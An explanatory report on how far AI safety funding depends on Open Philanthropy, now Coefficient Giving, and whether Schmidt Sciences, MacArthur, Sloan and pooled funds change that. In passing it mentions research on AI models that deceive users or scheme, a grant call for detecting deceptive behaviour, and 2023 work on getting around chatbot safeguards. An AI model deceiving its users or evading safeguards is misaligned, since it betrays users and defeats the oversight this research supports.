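# Science foundations and AI safety's dependence on Open Philanthropy

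## How much does AI safety depend on one funder, and why does that worry people?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Its main concern is catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Technical researchers measure whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, study models that deceive their users, and design safeguards meant to hold even when a model works against them. Others work on policy, such as export controls or independent audits of AI companies. Non-profits like Redwood Research do much of this work, alongside university groups, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and teams inside the AI companies.

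Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to small research groups that relied on gifts from a few private donors in the 2000s. Larger sums arrived from 2015 on, and the main grantmaker was Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By 2023 it had administered $330 million in grants for the field.

Coefficient Giving advises donors and has no fortune of its own. Most of the money it directs belongs to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). When it was still called Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures had no full-time staff and relied on research from it and GiveWell. All three have close ties to effective altruism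 (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Most early AI safety funders came from EA.

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it planned to serve many more donors and turned its programmes into funds that any large donor can pay into (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the year before, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That was roughly a fifth of everything it directed, but it covers all its causes, including malaria and farm animals, so it is weak evidence of how much other donors gave to AI safety.

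### The share then and now

By a rough estimate, Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety around the start of 2025. Individual organisations often got about 80% of their budgets from it.

For the present, the fullest figures are in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by Manifund, itself a small grantmaking platform. Adding up the rows of the edition of 1 November 2026 gives these shares:

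| Funder | 2025, $M | Share | Expected 2026, $M | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
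| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 1% | 33 | 2% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Many of these numbers are best guesses, and some money is counted twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving funds a group that then makes its own grants. Two of the larger 2026 entries are especially uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, was finalising a little over $130 million in June but had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, has taken down the page that listed its $200 million target. If the Foundation gives only $130 million and Longview only matches its 2025 figure, Coefficient Giving's share is 63%.

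Moskovitz also gives through other channels. He is paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, which had only one donor, Jaan Tallinn, until this year. The launch announcement for Lightcone Commons, a new pooled grant round, listed about $5 million more from him. Adding both sums to the Coefficient Giving row raises its share from 54% to about 56%.

Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding has fallen, though it is uncertain by how much. Other funders expect to give about $695 million more in 2026 than in 2025, with around four fifths of the increase coming from the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Astralis and Macroscopic. (Astralis has no 2025 figure, so part of its $100 million may not be new.) Science foundations had almost nothing to do with this decline; Schmidt Sciences adds only $10 million. A summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*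 observed that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had long been in the field, and that AI's growing prominence had brought in few new donors.

If Coefficient Giving stopped its funding, the amount other funders would need to find has grown from $409 million in 2025 to a billion dollars in 2026. The pace is still rising. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported committing $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August alone, compared with $351 million in the whole of 2025.

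### What happens when the donor leaves

The most obvious worry is that the donor will change its priorities. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It stressed that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision was not a judgment on the value of the work.

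Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the areas it would stop funding, so readers pieced one together in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, the EA Forum's post about the announcement. Their list included wild animals, invertebrates and "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs the discussion site LessWrong, reported that Lightcone could apparently no longer receive grants either, although it works on AI safety. Moskovitz replied to many of the comments. He explained that each area he funded without conviction used up his attention, political influence and tolerance for stress, which he called "more finite than capital".

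A cut of under 5% is small for the field, but it can take away nearly all of an affected organisation's funding. By one estimate from around the start of 2025, groups in categories that Good Ventures would not fund had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money available. In a Survival and Flourishing Fund round from that period, these groups faced a funding bar perhaps 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants did.

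Some of this has since been reversed. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy groups, and in 2026 Moskovitz put money into Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched. The break turned out to be narrower and shorter than it looked in 2024, but no grantee could have planned on that.

A second large donor would only partly solve the problem. The field briefly had one in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began giving on a large scale. Moskovitz recalled in the forum discussion that FTX's arrival had felt like the beginning of a plurality of funders. FTX collapsed that November, and Campos and Schiff cite the episode as evidence that relying on a few wealthy people is dangerous.

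### Can grantees diversify?

Coefficient Giving wants its grantees to find other donors. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which it published a month before changing its name from Open Philanthropy, says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source. If such a grantee limits Good Ventures to half of its budget, each new dollar from another donor lets it accept about one more from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has occasionally made formal commitments to match other donations one to one. It also estimates that the grants it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant in AI safety. That estimate should be treated with some caution because it comes from an appeal for donors, but the reasoning behind it is sound enough, since outside donors can fund good work that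 Good Ventures will not.

Some effective altruists reply that large organisations cannot follow this advice. If one donor supplies a share *S* of a field's money, then the average organisation, weighted by budget, must also get a share *S* of its income from that donor. A group with a budget under $500,000 can rely less on the donor because it barely affects the average, but groups spending $5 million or more make up much of the average and mostly cannot. By one count, Open Philanthropy supplied 89% of effective altruist funding across all causes in 2023, excluding GiveWell's own money. At that level, large organisations would have to cut their budgets deeply to become independent, and proponents of this argument judged that independence was not worth the cuts.

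The identity is correct, but how much it limits organisations depends on *S*, Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding. Suppose organisations with half of the field's budget take no more than 50% of their money from Coefficient Giving. At its 2025 share of 72%, the other half would have to take at least 94% of their money from it. At 54%, they would have to take at least 58%. So a 50% limit that was out of reach for most large AI safety groups in 2025 may now be within reach for many. The argument also assumes a fixed pool of money, and every grant from a government, or from a foundation missing from the table, loosens the constraint further.

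Very large grants can create new organisations that depend on one donor for all their funding, at least for their first years. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. (Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.) In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution calls the donor its "sole funder to start" and hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources once it has results.

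### One set of judgements

Even a donor who never leaves will make mistakes, and in this field mistakes are hard to detect. Campos and Schiff point out that nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen or credit its absence to a particular grant. An environmental funder can measure carbon emissions or water quality, but an AI safety funder has to rely on strategic views about which kinds of work lower the risk. Informed people disagree about questions as basic as whether a company like Anthropic makes things better or worse. When one funder supplies most of the money, its views determine what gets done, and it sees few results that could correct them.

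The funder concedes much of this. In its 2025 appeal, Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to see how much progress in AI was raising the value of technical safety work. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller pooled fund, had been making independent grants in that area in the meantime. It also said that in policy, the source of money matters as much as the amount. A conservative think tank benefits from having donors recognised as conservative, and a group working on European law benefits from having European donors.

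Habryka went further, describing the 2024 exit as a "blacklist" of methods, associations and conclusions. He feared that researchers would stop following arguments to unpopular conclusions. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy staff had repeatedly discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a similar scheme, Lightspeed Grants, which he saw as ways to broaden the funding base. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it, accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time, and agreed that Good Ventures' position as sole funder was hindering more diverse funding.

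Another participant in the forum discussion offered one defense of concentrated funding, which was that with many funders, nobody can stop a grant that embarrasses everyone. FTX's money, for example, had flowed quickly into projects that later made the whole movement look bad. This is a real drawback of diversification, but it matters most to people who trust the dominant funder's judgment of what is embarrassing, and that judgment was in dispute.

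The funders in the table also don't all form their opinions independently. Coefficient Giving gave Longview early operating support, made a $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact (one of the four smaller funders) and, as of October 2025, advised more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. The field is insular, which makes the funders' outlooks overlap even more.

### Money or grantmakers?

Another objection is that the field no longer lacks money. "The main thing preventing us from scaling our impact is staff time," Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026. A new AI grantmaker there can expect to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and when a hiring round falls short, some of the money remains unspent. The organisation has shortened its investigations in response. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman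 set up an institute.

Sceptics question how scarce grantmaking skill is. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, twelve part-time recommenders recommended $63 million across 115 grants. Coefficient Giving's staff have answered that choosing among applications is the quick part. They now spend more of their time identifying missing organisations and recruiting founders for them, which takes far longer per dollar. They also acknowledge that good groups are left waiting for renewal because no one is free to review them.

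If they are right, the real shortage is of evaluators, and a new funder will help little unless it brings its own. Evaluators are also concentrated at present. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 full-time staff on AI safety, and its estimates for all the other funders in the table add up to about 65. Coefficient Giving's share of staff is therefore 54%, the same as its share of the money.

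### Donors with AI shares

The last worry is conflicts of interest, an old problem that diversification could make worse. Campos and Schiff compare the social ties between AI safety people and AI developers to close friendships between environmental activists and oil executives, and suggest that such ties may keep funders away from projects that industry leaders would find hostile. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics say the grant sped up AI progress. Defenders say that OpenAI would have found the money anyway, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety.

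More of the money now depends on the value of AI shares. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, and without the $250 million the Foundation is expected to give, Coefficient Giving's share of 2026 funding would be 62%. Even more may come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledges were worth about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, but they are not legally binding.

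Some of that money will probably reach the organisations that test AI companies' models and argue for rules to bind those companies. Critics argue that, even without giving orders, donors who believe in their company will tend to support research and evaluation that fit its plans, while groups calling for binding limits or a halt will grow more slowly. They compare this to a drug company paying the institute that assesses its drugs, which is a poor arrangement even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest. But the staff of AI companies disagree among themselves, and some may well fund their employer's critics. Tracking which organisations grow would test the prediction, but the money is too new for that.

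Two funders have already taken precautions. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that when it and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither has a financial interest in companies that its policy grants might affect. This policy covers only their own new investments, not the shares that other donors hold.

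## What do Schmidt Sciences, MacArthur and Sloan fund, and is it enough to matter?

Schmidt Sciences, the MacArthur Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation are mainstream foundations, meaning they did not grow out of effective altruism or the AI safety community. All three fund work on AI, but only Schmidt Sciences has an AI safety programme. MacArthur mostly funds work on AI's effects on society, and Sloan funds research on how AI is changing science.

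### Schmidt Sciences

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024. Its AI safety programme is now called Science of Trustworthy AI, and was called AI Safety Science in 2025. Researchers usually apply through requests for proposals (RFPs), public calls in which a funder states what it will fund and invites applications. The programme has had five rounds:

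| Round | Size of each grant | Length | Result by 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort, February 2025 | about $370,000 on average | – | 27 projects, $10M in total |
| Inference-time compute, 2025 | up to $500,000 | 12–18 months | 20 projects, no total published |
| Science of Trustworthy AI, 2026 | up to $1M, or $1M to $5M and more | 1–3 years | no awards announced |
| Interpretability, 2026 | $300,000 to $1M | – | no awards announced |
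| Multi-agent safety, 2026 (joint) | up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1M | 1–2 years | no awards announced |

Schmidt Sciences' first cohort is developing methods for testing large language models, according to *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) opened the second round, which dealt with models that use extra computation to reason before they answer. Applicants had to write only 500 words for the first stage.

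Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists 20 projects from that second round; Manifund counts 21. At the maximum grant size, 20 projects would have cost $10 million, but the two awards with published sums were only $300,000 (Tech Policy Lab, *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award*, 2026) and $92,364 (Ohio State University, *Event Recap*, 2026). If those two are typical, the whole round cost about $4 million.

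The 2026 rounds offered larger grants. Schmidt Sciences said in its main RFP that it was most interested in proposals for more than $1 million, and it gave priority to projects that would be the lead researcher's main focus. It also offered time on its own computers and help from software engineers. Its separate interpretability RFP was for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models.

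The multi-agent RFP covered risks that arise when many AI systems with different owners interact. Schmidt Sciences ran it with Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) put the total at up to $10 million, enough for ten maximum-size grants. The funders have not published how much each is paying.

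Schmidt Sciences was due to decide on the first two of these RFPs in the summer and on the joint one in the autumn, but Manifund found no awardees from any of them by 1 November. Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Schmidt Sciences' website still listed no successor. Manifund estimates that only about two of its full-time staff work on AI safety. The grants may have been made on time, since universities announced some of the inference-time awards almost a year after that round's first deadline. But without known awardees, the $20 million expected from Schmidt for 2026 is still a guess.

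The Schmidts could afford to give much more to AI safety. By 2023 they had committed $125 million to advancing AI research through another venture, Schmidt Futures, and had announced $148 million to help postdoctoral researchers apply AI to science, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). AI safety is a small part of their AI giving, and Manifund describes the rest of Schmidt Sciences' AI portfolio as aimed more at beneficial uses and faster progress in capabilities.

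### MacArthur and Humanity AI

In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation and nine other US foundations launched Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years. The other members are Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Packard and the Siegel Family Endowment. Each has committed to making grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Members make their own "aligned" grants, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund.

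"Security" could in principle include catastrophic risk. The examples in the launch announcement, however, were driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending.

The MacArthur Foundation's first aligned grants came to $10 million. It gave $2 million each to the AI Now Institute for work on national security and AI, the Brookings Institution for AI policy, and the London School of Economics for a forum on AI and social science. It gave $1 million each to New America for dialogues on geopolitics, the Pulitzer Center for journalism, and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth for research on jobs and the economy. Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group received $500,000 each.

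None of the grant descriptions mentions catastrophic risk. AI Now, Brookings and New America come closest, and some of their work may turn out to be relevant. Their grants total $5 million, half of the portfolio, which is a generous upper limit on the funding that concerns catastrophic risk. None of it is for technical safety research.

The pooled fund, Humanity AI, looks similar. It made its first $8 million of grants in May 2026, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The largest, $3 million, was for a programme that brings people together in libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI. Nine named organisations received $500,000 each, and none is a technical AI safety group. The fund also planned a $10 million open call for the summer, which might have suited some AI policy groups.

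These foundations had similar priorities before Humanity AI existed. In 2023 The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that MacArthur and Ford were funding research on bias in AI systems, including at Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, while Open Philanthropy was the main supporter of the Center for AI Safety. Humanity AI now funds Gebru's institute. The harms it studies are real, but MacArthur would have to change its priorities as well as its budget to become a large funder of work on catastrophic risk.

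### Sloan and Hewlett

The Sloan Foundation has no AI safety programme. Its current programmes range from economics and energy to film and theatre, and it has closed one on biosecurity. Its technology programme is exploring whether scientists can trust and reproduce results they get with machine learning. The programme's recent highlighted grants were between $100,000 and $400,000, according to Arizona State University's *Exploratory Grantmaking in Technology*.

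In 2025 Sloan also offered postdoctoral fellowships of up to $250,000 for research on AI's effects on science. Its *Call for submissions* allowed work on the alignment of AI systems used in science but excluded general AI ethics and safety, on the grounds that others already covered those topics "much more substantially". If other foundations think the same way, Coefficient Giving's size may be keeping some of them out of the field.

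The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation has funded work closer to the field's main concern. It gave University of Virginia researchers $3.4 million to examine how well AI models' benchmark scores track their abilities in a real biology laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. The grant is about a third the size of MacArthur's first portfolio, and the research bears directly on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

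### Pooled funds

Mainstream foundations have also contributed to funds alongside AI companies. The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn. It gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum, an industry body that those four companies founded, took over managing the fund in 2025. The fund has announced no grantees in 2026, and Manifund thinks it is winding down.

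The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, is larger. Its partners include Schmidt Sciences, several governments' research bodies, and AI companies. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the total funding as £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Schmidt's contribution is not public.

The Alignment Project's first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Reviewers rejected most applications at the first stage, when they assessed relevance and quality, so the total is a poor measure of how much good work lacks money. The 41 applications rejected after being shortlisted are better evidence, though some of those may have been weak too.

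### How much more money would it take?

According to Manifund's figures for 2026, Coefficient Giving will give $1 billion and all the other funders together will give about $852 million. The others would have to give another $148 million to bring Coefficient Giving's share down to half. That is more than seven times what Schmidt Sciences expects to give to AI safety this year.

The gap depends on some uncertain numbers:

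| Assumption for 2026 | Coefficient Giving's share | Extra needed to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's figures as they stand | 54% | $148M |
| Count Moskovitz's gifts through other funds as Coefficient Giving's | 56% | $216M |
| OpenAI Foundation gives $130M and Longview $60M | 63% | $408M |
| Count all of Humanity AI as AI safety money | 51% | $48M |

Humanity AI's pledge works out to $100 million a year. Even if all of it went to AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share would fall by only three percentage points. If a tenth of it is relevant, and the whole Hewlett grant is counted in one year, the share would fall by less than half a point. Coefficient Giving's budget is also growing, and for each extra dollar it gives, other funders must give another dollar just to keep the gap the same.

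Mainstream foundations barely matter to the field as a whole at present, but they matter more in universities. According to Ohio State University, its faculty have received at least $592,000 from Schmidt Sciences and over $800,000 from Coefficient Giving, so Schmidt supplied roughly two fifths of the two funders' combined total. This is only one university, but a typical academic project needs a few hundred thousand dollars, which Schmidt can easily provide. But Redwood Research has a grant from Coefficient Giving of more than $70 million over two years, and replacing it would take more each year than Schmidt's entire AI safety budget.

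### Who can take the money?

Schmidt's terms also suit universities better than most other groups. The first obstacle is its limit on indirect costs, the share of a grant that an institution takes for overheads such as buildings and administration. Schmidt Sciences caps these at 10% of the award. (Sloan's fellowships allowed 20% on top of direct costs, which is about 17% of the total.)

If a non-profit's overheads equal 30% of its direct research costs, a $1 million grant from Schmidt leaves it $170,000 short. It can spend $900,000 on research, but that brings $270,000 of overheads, and the grant covers only $100,000 of them. A university may be able to absorb the shortfall. A small AI safety group would probably use its general funds, which often come from Coefficient Giving, so a new grant can leave it needing more money from its existing donor. The group can reduce the shortfall by charging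 engineers, computing and conferences directly to the project, as Schmidt has allowed.

Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the full RFP for multi-agent research, which includes other terms. The money must go to a university, a non-profit or a similar charitable body. A company can join a project but not lead it. Independent researchers can apply, but they must then find an eligible host or a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages the grant for them. Foreign institutions without US charitable status need a check that their status is equivalent. Schmidt pays for the check, which can take up to 90 days.

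Schmidt Sciences usually funds multi-year projects as a series of one-year gifts. Renewal depends on progress and is not guaranteed, which is awkward for a group that wants to hire permanent staff. Schmidt makes exceptions where a university must have a postdoctoral researcher's full salary in hand before hiring. By contrast, Coefficient Giving gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact three years of general support in a single grant. Schmidt is generous in other respects. It will pay a project's entire cost and normally makes no claim on the results.

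The joint RFP also forbids lobbying, attempts to influence legislation and political activity, and it excludes research whose main purpose is to advocate a particular policy or law. Some effective altruists argue that research charities already have plenty of money, while groups that lobby don't have enough. If they are right, Schmidt's grants add money where it is least scarce. Humanity AI funds some advocacy, for example at the Center for Democracy and Technology, but that grant is for AI governance that respects civil rights and liberties.

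These terms therefore leave advocacy organisations, start-ups, and researchers without a host most reliant on existing funders. Training programmes and shared offices are also a poor fit for grants tied to a research project.

### FAR.AI's five funders

FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research and runs workshops, is a useful test because it has raised money from both Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it obtained commitments of over $30 million in 2025. Its other principal supporters were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. FAR.AI says this diversity protects it against changes in the funding environment.

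FAR.AI has not published how much of the $30 million came from each funder, but the average grants made by three of them allow a rough estimate. Those averages were about $370,000 in Schmidt's first cohort, $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and $460,000 in the AI Safety Fund's cohort of 11. If FAR.AI received one average grant from each, the three supplied about $1.2 million, or 4% of the total. FAR.AI is larger than most applicants and may well have received more, but even five times as much would be only a fifth of the total. Coefficient Giving is the most likely source of most of the rest.

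The five funders also partly overlap. Schmidt and Tallinn both paid into the AI Safety Fund, and Tallinn was the Survival and Flourishing Fund's only donor at the time. The AI Safety Fund appears to be closing, so FAR.AI may soon have one fewer funder. FAR.AI plans to spend the money on a governance team, fellowships and more workshops, among other things, and none of these fits easily into Schmidt's research grants. FAR.AI has shown that an independent safety group can get money from Schmidt, but not that it could manage without Coefficient Giving.

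### Schmidt's ties to AI companies

Schmidt's money is more independent of Coefficient Giving than of the AI industry. OpenAI provided free access to its models for Schmidt's first two rounds, and Schmidt Sciences has since offered credits from "frontier model providers". One of the first 27 awards went to a member of OpenAI's board. Google DeepMind is a partner in the multi-agent RFP, where the funder of each winning project can attach further conditions to the award.

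Free access helps academics, who often cannot afford to run large experiments on the newest models. It also gives companies some leverage, because they could withdraw the credits from researchers whose findings they disliked. There is no public sign that any company has done this to Schmidt's grantees. Grantees could protect themselves by paying for access out of their grants, or by using models whose weights anyone can download, though the best of those are some months behind.

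## Does mainstream money bring credibility and new researchers?

A foundation that supplies 1% or 2% of a field's money could still matter if its name or grants did something that Coefficient Giving's cannot. Supporters of mainstream funding claim that a well-known science funder makes AI safety more respectable to academics and officials, and that its grants draw in researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a famous funder could improve the field's reputation while giving all its money to people already in it.

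### How the field looks from outside

Until quite recently, most academics dismissed AI alignment as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Both spoke to the online publication Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. The article is mostly critical of the people Coefficient Giving supports, even though Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

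The article describes a field with its own donors, training programmes and places to publish. Donors with ties to effective altruism fund many of the non-profits and programmes that train newcomers, such as MATS. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has a founder and several researchers who came from leading AI companies, and has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and Longview. In the San Francisco Bay Area, safety researchers often have close friends and partners at the AI companies. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these ties in good faith, but the ties still look like conflicts of interest.

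Much of the research also bypasses peer review. Researchers post it as preprints, on LessWrong, or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, where new members must first earn the trust of existing ones. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer a model's inner workings, keep reinventing existing methods. Another group of researchers has compared studies of "scheming" AI models to the ape language research of 50 years ago, in which scientists saw what they hoped to see.

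Defenders reply that the field needs to move fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, says even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time in AI. Peer reviewers are also unpaid and overworked, and so many now use ChatGPT to do their reviews that ICML, a major machine learning conference, has condemned the practice. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, says people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before a conference starts.

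These are good reasons to post results early, but researchers can do that and still submit the paper to a conference afterwards. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't submit, they cited time, but also said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them and that they didn't know how to write conference papers.

### Does the funder's name matter?

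A grant from Schmidt Sciences changes who pays for research, but not where the results are published or the researchers' social circles. Professors publish in peer-reviewed venues because their careers depend on it, whoever funds them. Funding more academics may therefore improve the field's reputation more than the donor's name does.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million to Mila, the Montreal institute where Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, works. Of this, $1.6 million was for Bengio and his co-investigators (Open Philanthropy 2017). In a LessWrong discussion, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter called it "really good news" that Bengio was leading the work, because he had so much credibility. The commenter had found him dismissive of the issue three years earlier, and thought a conference run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned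 with risks from technology, had changed his mind. Another commenter gave some of the credit to Krueger, then one of Bengio's students, who ran safety meetups at Mila. Colleagues had persuaded Bengio before the grant arrived, and AI safety gained credibility from his involvement even though the money came from an EA funder.

Officials and the public may take a mainstream name more seriously. Eric Schmidt has argued for AI safety protocols in The Wall Street Journal, which reaches many people who do not read LessWrong. Schmidt Sciences is also a partner in the Alignment Project, which has Bengio on its advisory board. But British officials lead the project, and they did not need a foundation to convince them that alignment mattered. People from the field have also entered government without a mainstream sponsor. Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit that METR grew out of, became head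 of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Academic opinion was already changing. Saphra calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Schmidt made its first AI safety grants only in 2025, so it can't have caused much of that growth.

### Who was in Schmidt's first cohort?

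The claim about new researchers is easier to check than the claim about credibility. When Schmidt Sciences announced its first 27 projects, one of its aims was to "elevate underutilized academic expertise". According to its programme page, AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models but have weak commercial reasons to work on basic safety science. "Underutilized" could describe academics who work on other subjects or academics who already work on safety but lack money and computing power, and only grants to the first group add people to the field.

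The cohort's best-known researchers included Bengio, Zico Kolter, Arvind Narayanan, Daniel Kang and Bo Li. Open Philanthropy has funded work by at least four of these five, and it began funding Bengio's work more than seven years before Schmidt did.

Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, received $330,000 over three years from Open Philanthropy to research adversarial robustness, the ability of models to withstand inputs designed to fool them. His work "has long focused" on safety and robustness, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. In 2023 he published research showing how to get around the safeguards on ChatGPT and other chatbots.

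Kang's two funders paid for very similar work. In January 2024 he got $800,000 to develop benchmarks of how well AI agents can hack, according to Good Ventures' *University of Illinois Foundation*. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, reports that his Schmidt project also involves benchmarks of agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Schmidt grant did not bring Kang to the subject, though it may well have paid for more or better benchmarks.

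Narayanan looks more like an outsider. He is a Princeton computer scientist known for *AI Snake Oil*, which is sceptical of many claims about AI. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton $863,143 for his project on measuring how well AI can do AI research, although one might expect only a mainstream foundation to attract a researcher like him.

Li is a partial exception. The only related grant on record is $30,000 from Open Philanthropy to Virtue AI, a company Li co-founded, for prizes at a 2024 safety competition. But Li was not new to the subject either. In 2023, Li won an award at a leading conference for a benchmark of how trustworthy language models are, according to an online *Faculty Profile*.

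None of the five, then, is a clear case of someone Schmidt brought into AI safety. But they are weak evidence about the other 22 projects, because announcements name famous people, who are the most likely to have had earlier grants. Even if the five were a random sample of the 27 project leaders, finding four with Open Philanthropy money would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with anywhere from 9 to 26 of the 27 having it.

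Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees*, which covers all its rounds, shows similar overlap. It includes Krueger, as well as Karthik Narasimhan of Princeton, who had received about $1 million for a software engineering benchmark, according to Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*. Through a separate fellowship programme, Schmidt has funded Gleave and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, both of whom already ran safety organisations.

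The case for Schmidt's grants is stronger for the less famous awardees. One first-round project applies measurement theory, which psychologists use to design tests for people, to AI benchmarks. According to the Tech Policy Lab, Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington won a second-round grant to study whether language models engage in motivated reasoning, another idea from psychology. Projects like these may bring in expertise that the field lacks, though their leaders might have found the money elsewhere.

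Grants to established professors can also add new researchers, because professors use them to pay students. Saphra and a co-author, Sarah Wiegreffe, have observed that students need advisers, and an adviser with two grants can usually take on more students. If plenty of students want to work on safety, as Saphra says, Schmidt may add most of its new researchers this way.

### Open Philanthropy was already recruiting academics

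The main reason to doubt that Schmidt brings in many new researchers is that Open Philanthropy was looking for the same people, with more money. In early 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months, four times the funding for Schmidt's first cohort. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) encouraged applications from people who had "barely thought about" the topics. Applicants, including graduate students, started with a 300-word expression of interest, and new professors could ask for money to start a laboratory.

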